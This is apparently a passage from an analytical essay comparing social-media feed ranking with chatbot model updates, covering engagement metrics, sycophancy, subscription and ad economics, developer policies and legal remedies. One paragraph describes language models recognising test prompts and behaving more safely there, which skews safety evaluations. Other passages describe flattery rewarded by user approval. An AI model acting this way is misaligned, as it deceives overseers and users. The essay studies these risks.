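| Videos that viewers regretted | Partly prevented by surveys | Not prevented, but perhaps corrected sooner |
| Conspiracy videos that viewers liked | Not prevented by viewers' ratings; needs outside raters | Not prevented, but probably corrected sooner |
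| Quarrels and rumours rewarded by MSI | Partly prevented by users' ratings of posts | Not prevented, but probably corrected sooner |

One objection is that a company cannot really change its metric while its incentives stay the same. Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that experiments consistently find higher long-run retention with engagement ranking than with chronological feeds, so an owner who wants people to keep coming back has a lasting reason to prefer engagement. Staff may have a reason too. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which connects research with technology policy, says companies often tie employees' performance measures to engagement.

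But chronological feeds are not the only alternative. The 2024 paper by Cunningham and staff and researchers from several platforms concluded that signals other than engagement "can improve outcomes both for platforms and for society", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*. Academics have also spent two years working with Meta employees on a version of Facebook's feed that responds to volunteers' own feedback, according to the Social Science Research Council. If people who use such a feed stay as long as everyone else, the conflict between a better metric and the owner's interests is smaller than Cunningham's comparison suggests.

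Some failures might have happened without any ranking at all. *Signal Boost Autumn 2025* (ncase, 2025) describes a simulated social network, with language models as its users, that developed familiar problems even without a ranking algorithm. Language models are imperfect substitutes for people, and ncase advises scepticism, but the result fits the finding that switching off feed algorithms had little effect on political hostility. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute) similarly treats platforms as complex systems, which makes it hard to blame the algorithm for everything that happens on them.

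The second premise is therefore too broad. The platforms' failures in the table did follow from launching whatever raised a metric that harmful content could also raise, but A/B testing did not cause them by itself, and it probably did little to divide whole societies. The owners' incentives influenced which metric they chose and better explain why they were slow to correct it.

### How a chatbot differs from a feed

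A ranking change can only reorder what people have posted, whereas a model update changes what the model writes in every kind of conversation at once. If engineers train a chatbot to be warmer, they may also alter what it tells someone about a lump, a business plan or a bug in a program. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that language models are far more intricate than feed algorithms, so engineers will find these side effects harder to predict. This is a reason for AI developers to be more careful than the platforms were.

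Feeds also have producers, who adapt only after a launch, as publishers and political parties did under Facebook's MSI. A chatbot writes its own answers. Training adapts those answers to earn a high reward, much as publishers adapted their posts, but this happens before the A/B test begins, so test users already see the adapted behaviour. In this respect, a short test is more informative for a model than for a feed, provided that the developer measures the behaviour in question. Users can still adapt slowly, for instance by coming to rely on a chatbot for company.

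Many of the tasks that people give to AI have answers that a computer can check, so on those tasks developers have less need to ask whether users liked the answers. If a model writes a program, for example, the developer can run it. Nie and colleagues distinguish useful assistants, which have objective tests and verifiable rewards, from social chatbots, whose goals are "ambiguous and subjective".

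Most consumer use of ChatGPT is not programming, where tests can check the output. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 40% of use as "doing", but that includes drafting text and making plans as well as programming. Another 11% is "expressing", such as personal reflection and play. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, which reports the same study of 1.58 million messages, breaks them down by subject: 28.3% were requests for guidance, 28.1% concerned writing and 21.3% were requests for information. A developer can check many facts automatically, but not advice about a marriage. For guidance and writing, which together account for more than half of the messages, it is still tempting to rely on users' approval instead. The platforms' experience is therefore a better guide to updates that change a chatbot's manner than to updates that improve its code, although a program can pass every test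 and still be hard to maintain.

Language models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, which a ranking formula cannot do, and may then behave better than usual. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of test prompts and answers all of those safely. The evaluation will measure a harmful-answer rate of 0.2%. This mainly distorts offline safety evaluations, which are supposed to stop a bad update that users like. Live A/B tests are less affected because they use real conversations.

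Finally, each model helps to build the next. OpenAI trains its models partly on ideal responses written by existing ones, and Meta trained each new character model on people's conversations with earlier versions. As a simplified model, suppose each generation inherits a fraction *r* of its predecessor's excess flattery, and its own training adds an amount *b*. Over many generations the excess approaches

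*b* / (1 − *r*)

If 80% of a model's flattery carries over to the next model through the training data, flattery settles at five times the amount that one round of training adds. Developers can lower that share by filtering the data, if they know what to look for. Ranking systems have a milder form of this problem, since they learn from clicks on their own rankings. But developers also use language models to write code and run experiments, so a fault could affect how they build and test later models. Withdrawing a bad update from users may therefore not remove its influence.

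### Subscriptions and advertising

OpenAI's claim that subscriptions align its interests with its users' is partly right. Suppose a user sends *n* messages a month, each of which costs the company *c* in computing and brings in *a* from advertising. If a subscriber pays a monthly fee of *F*, then

monthly profit from a subscriber = *F* − *c* × *n*

monthly profit from a user who sees advertisements = (*a* − *c*) × *n*

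Each extra message from a subscriber costs the company money, so the company has no direct reason to prolong conversations. With advertising, longer conversations are profitable whenever each extra message brings in more ad revenue than it costs to process.

But a company with subscribers still gains from anything that stops them cancelling. Suppose, for illustration, that each subscriber pays $20 a month and uses $5 of computing, and that 10% cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for ten months and brings in $150 after computing costs. If an update makes people more attached to the chatbot, they might use it 20% more, which raises computing costs to $6, but only 8% might cancel each month. The figure then rises to $175. The company earns the extra $25 whether people stay because the answers are better or because they have come to depend on the chatbot.

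Chatbots and social media are also becoming more alike. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* announced tests of ads in the United States for users of the free version and ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month. In May, OpenAI said it planned to extend them to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. By November, the ad business was growing fast, according to Osmundson's *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* (2026).

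Advertising in a chatbot may not reward the same behaviour as advertising in a feed. Osmundson advises advertisers to judge ChatGPT by sales and serious enquiries, because cheap clicks can mislead. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* says advertisements are useful when people are close to a decision. An advertiser who thinks this way will pay more to appear beside a question about which tent to buy than beside three hours of conversation about loneliness. OpenAI also does not allow advertisements near subjects such as mental health. Advertising may still reward frequent use, because someone who opens ChatGPT every day is more likely to have it open when they decide to buy a tent.

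Competition can push a company towards engagement even before it sells advertising. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI postponed its advertising plans during its "code red" of December 2025. A company funded by subscriptions still faces this competitive pressure, unlike a broadcaster with a fixed budget.

### What developers say about engagement

OpenAI's published policy is not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". The company says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. In August 2025 it also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

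Yet OpenAI also says that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It has since announced record numbers of daily and weekly users. This is consistent with its position on time spent, which is a different metric, and Bing had good reason to prefer return visits. But return visits, like time spent, can fall when answers improve. If ChatGPT solves somebody's problem on Monday, they may not need to come back on Tuesday. Hitzig objected that optimising for daily users goes against the spirit of OpenAI's principles, and thought the company probably did so by making the model more flattering. The claim about flattery is her inference, but the GPT-4o update makes it a reasonable one.

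In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic writes that Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's interest. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such friends because they "provide real positive value in our lives", not out of compulsion. A count of return visits includes both kinds of return. To tell them apart, a developer would need to ask people whether they were glad they had come back, or look for signs that they were neglecting other sources of support.

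The constitution sets a standard for how Claude should behave, but a company could follow it sincerely and still choose between two acceptable versions by their effect on usage. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude is central to its commercial success. The best evidence that such policies affect launches would be a case where a developer released an update despite a drop in return visits during testing, and published the results. Without such cases, the policies are evidence of what the companies intend, but they don't show whether the companies would accept lower usage to follow them.

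The third premise therefore partly holds. AI developers have no publishers to worry about, and they can check some answers automatically. But in ordinary conversation they face the platforms' central problem, a metric that can rise even as the product gets worse, and both subscriptions and advertising give them a reason to tolerate it.

### Which lessons carry over

In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for using the same remedies against social media and chatbot companies. They reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies, including settlements with tobacco and technology companies, and drew up one set of recommendations for lawsuits against both. They think damages alone are unlikely to make products safer. Their recommendations include holdout experiments, user surveys run by independent bodies, a senior compliance officer, an outside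 monitor who can audit the company, and internal company goals that align with the remedies. Ravi Iyer, a co-author, told USC Marshall that courts could make companies compete on whether their products "actually make people's lives better".

Tech Justice Law, one of the three organisations behind the framework, represents people suing chatbot companies, so it has an interest in strong remedies. The evidence also comes mostly from other industries. Chapman and colleagues accept that not every remedy will suit every case, and the differences between feeds and models affect some remedies more than others.

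Long holdouts are easier with AI models in one way, because a developer can keep an old model unchanged, whereas an old ranking system needs constant maintenance. They would also help to separate a bad update from an unfamiliar one. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* compares the anger over the loss of GPT-4o to the uproar that changes to Facebook once caused, and quotes the view of Google Docs staff that "users hate change". Such anger should fade over months, so a problem that persisted would more likely be a real loss of quality. But the held-out users would miss safety improvements, and a group large enough to reveal rare harm might contain hundreds of thousands of people. If the old model proved dangerous, the developer would have to end the comparison.

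Letting qualitative objections block a launch suits AI developers better than platforms. Nobody could review thousands of ranking changes a year by hand, but a team that ships five major updates a year can spend several days talking to each new model. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let such objections block launches. But reviewers' track records would build up slowly, since at one objection per update it would take eight years to collect 40 objections. Reviewers could learn faster by also recording their predictions about candidate versions that never launch.

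Testing combined changes is also more practical for AI developers than for platforms. A platform has far too many ranking changes to test every pair, but an update made of six adjustments needs only six extra versions, each with one adjustment left out. If flattery falls sharply in one version, engineers know which adjustment to investigate. However, each version requires its own training run, and the comparison can show a change in flattery only if the developer measures it.

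| Lesson from the platforms | Carries over? | What is different for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Long holdouts | In part | Old models are easy to preserve, but held-out users miss safety improvements |
| A recognised veto for qualitative objections | Yes | Reviewers have more time for each launch, but their records build up slowly |
| Tail metrics | Yes | Conversations can contain direct signs of distress, though privacy limits how closely developers can look |
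| Tests of combined changes | Yes | Developers can leave out one adjustment at a time, at the cost of extra training |
| Outside review | In part | Outsiders can question a public model themselves, but need the company's help to see live test results and reward signals |
| Tests on whole regions to see how publishers adapt | No | The model writes the answers, and has adapted to its rewards before the test |
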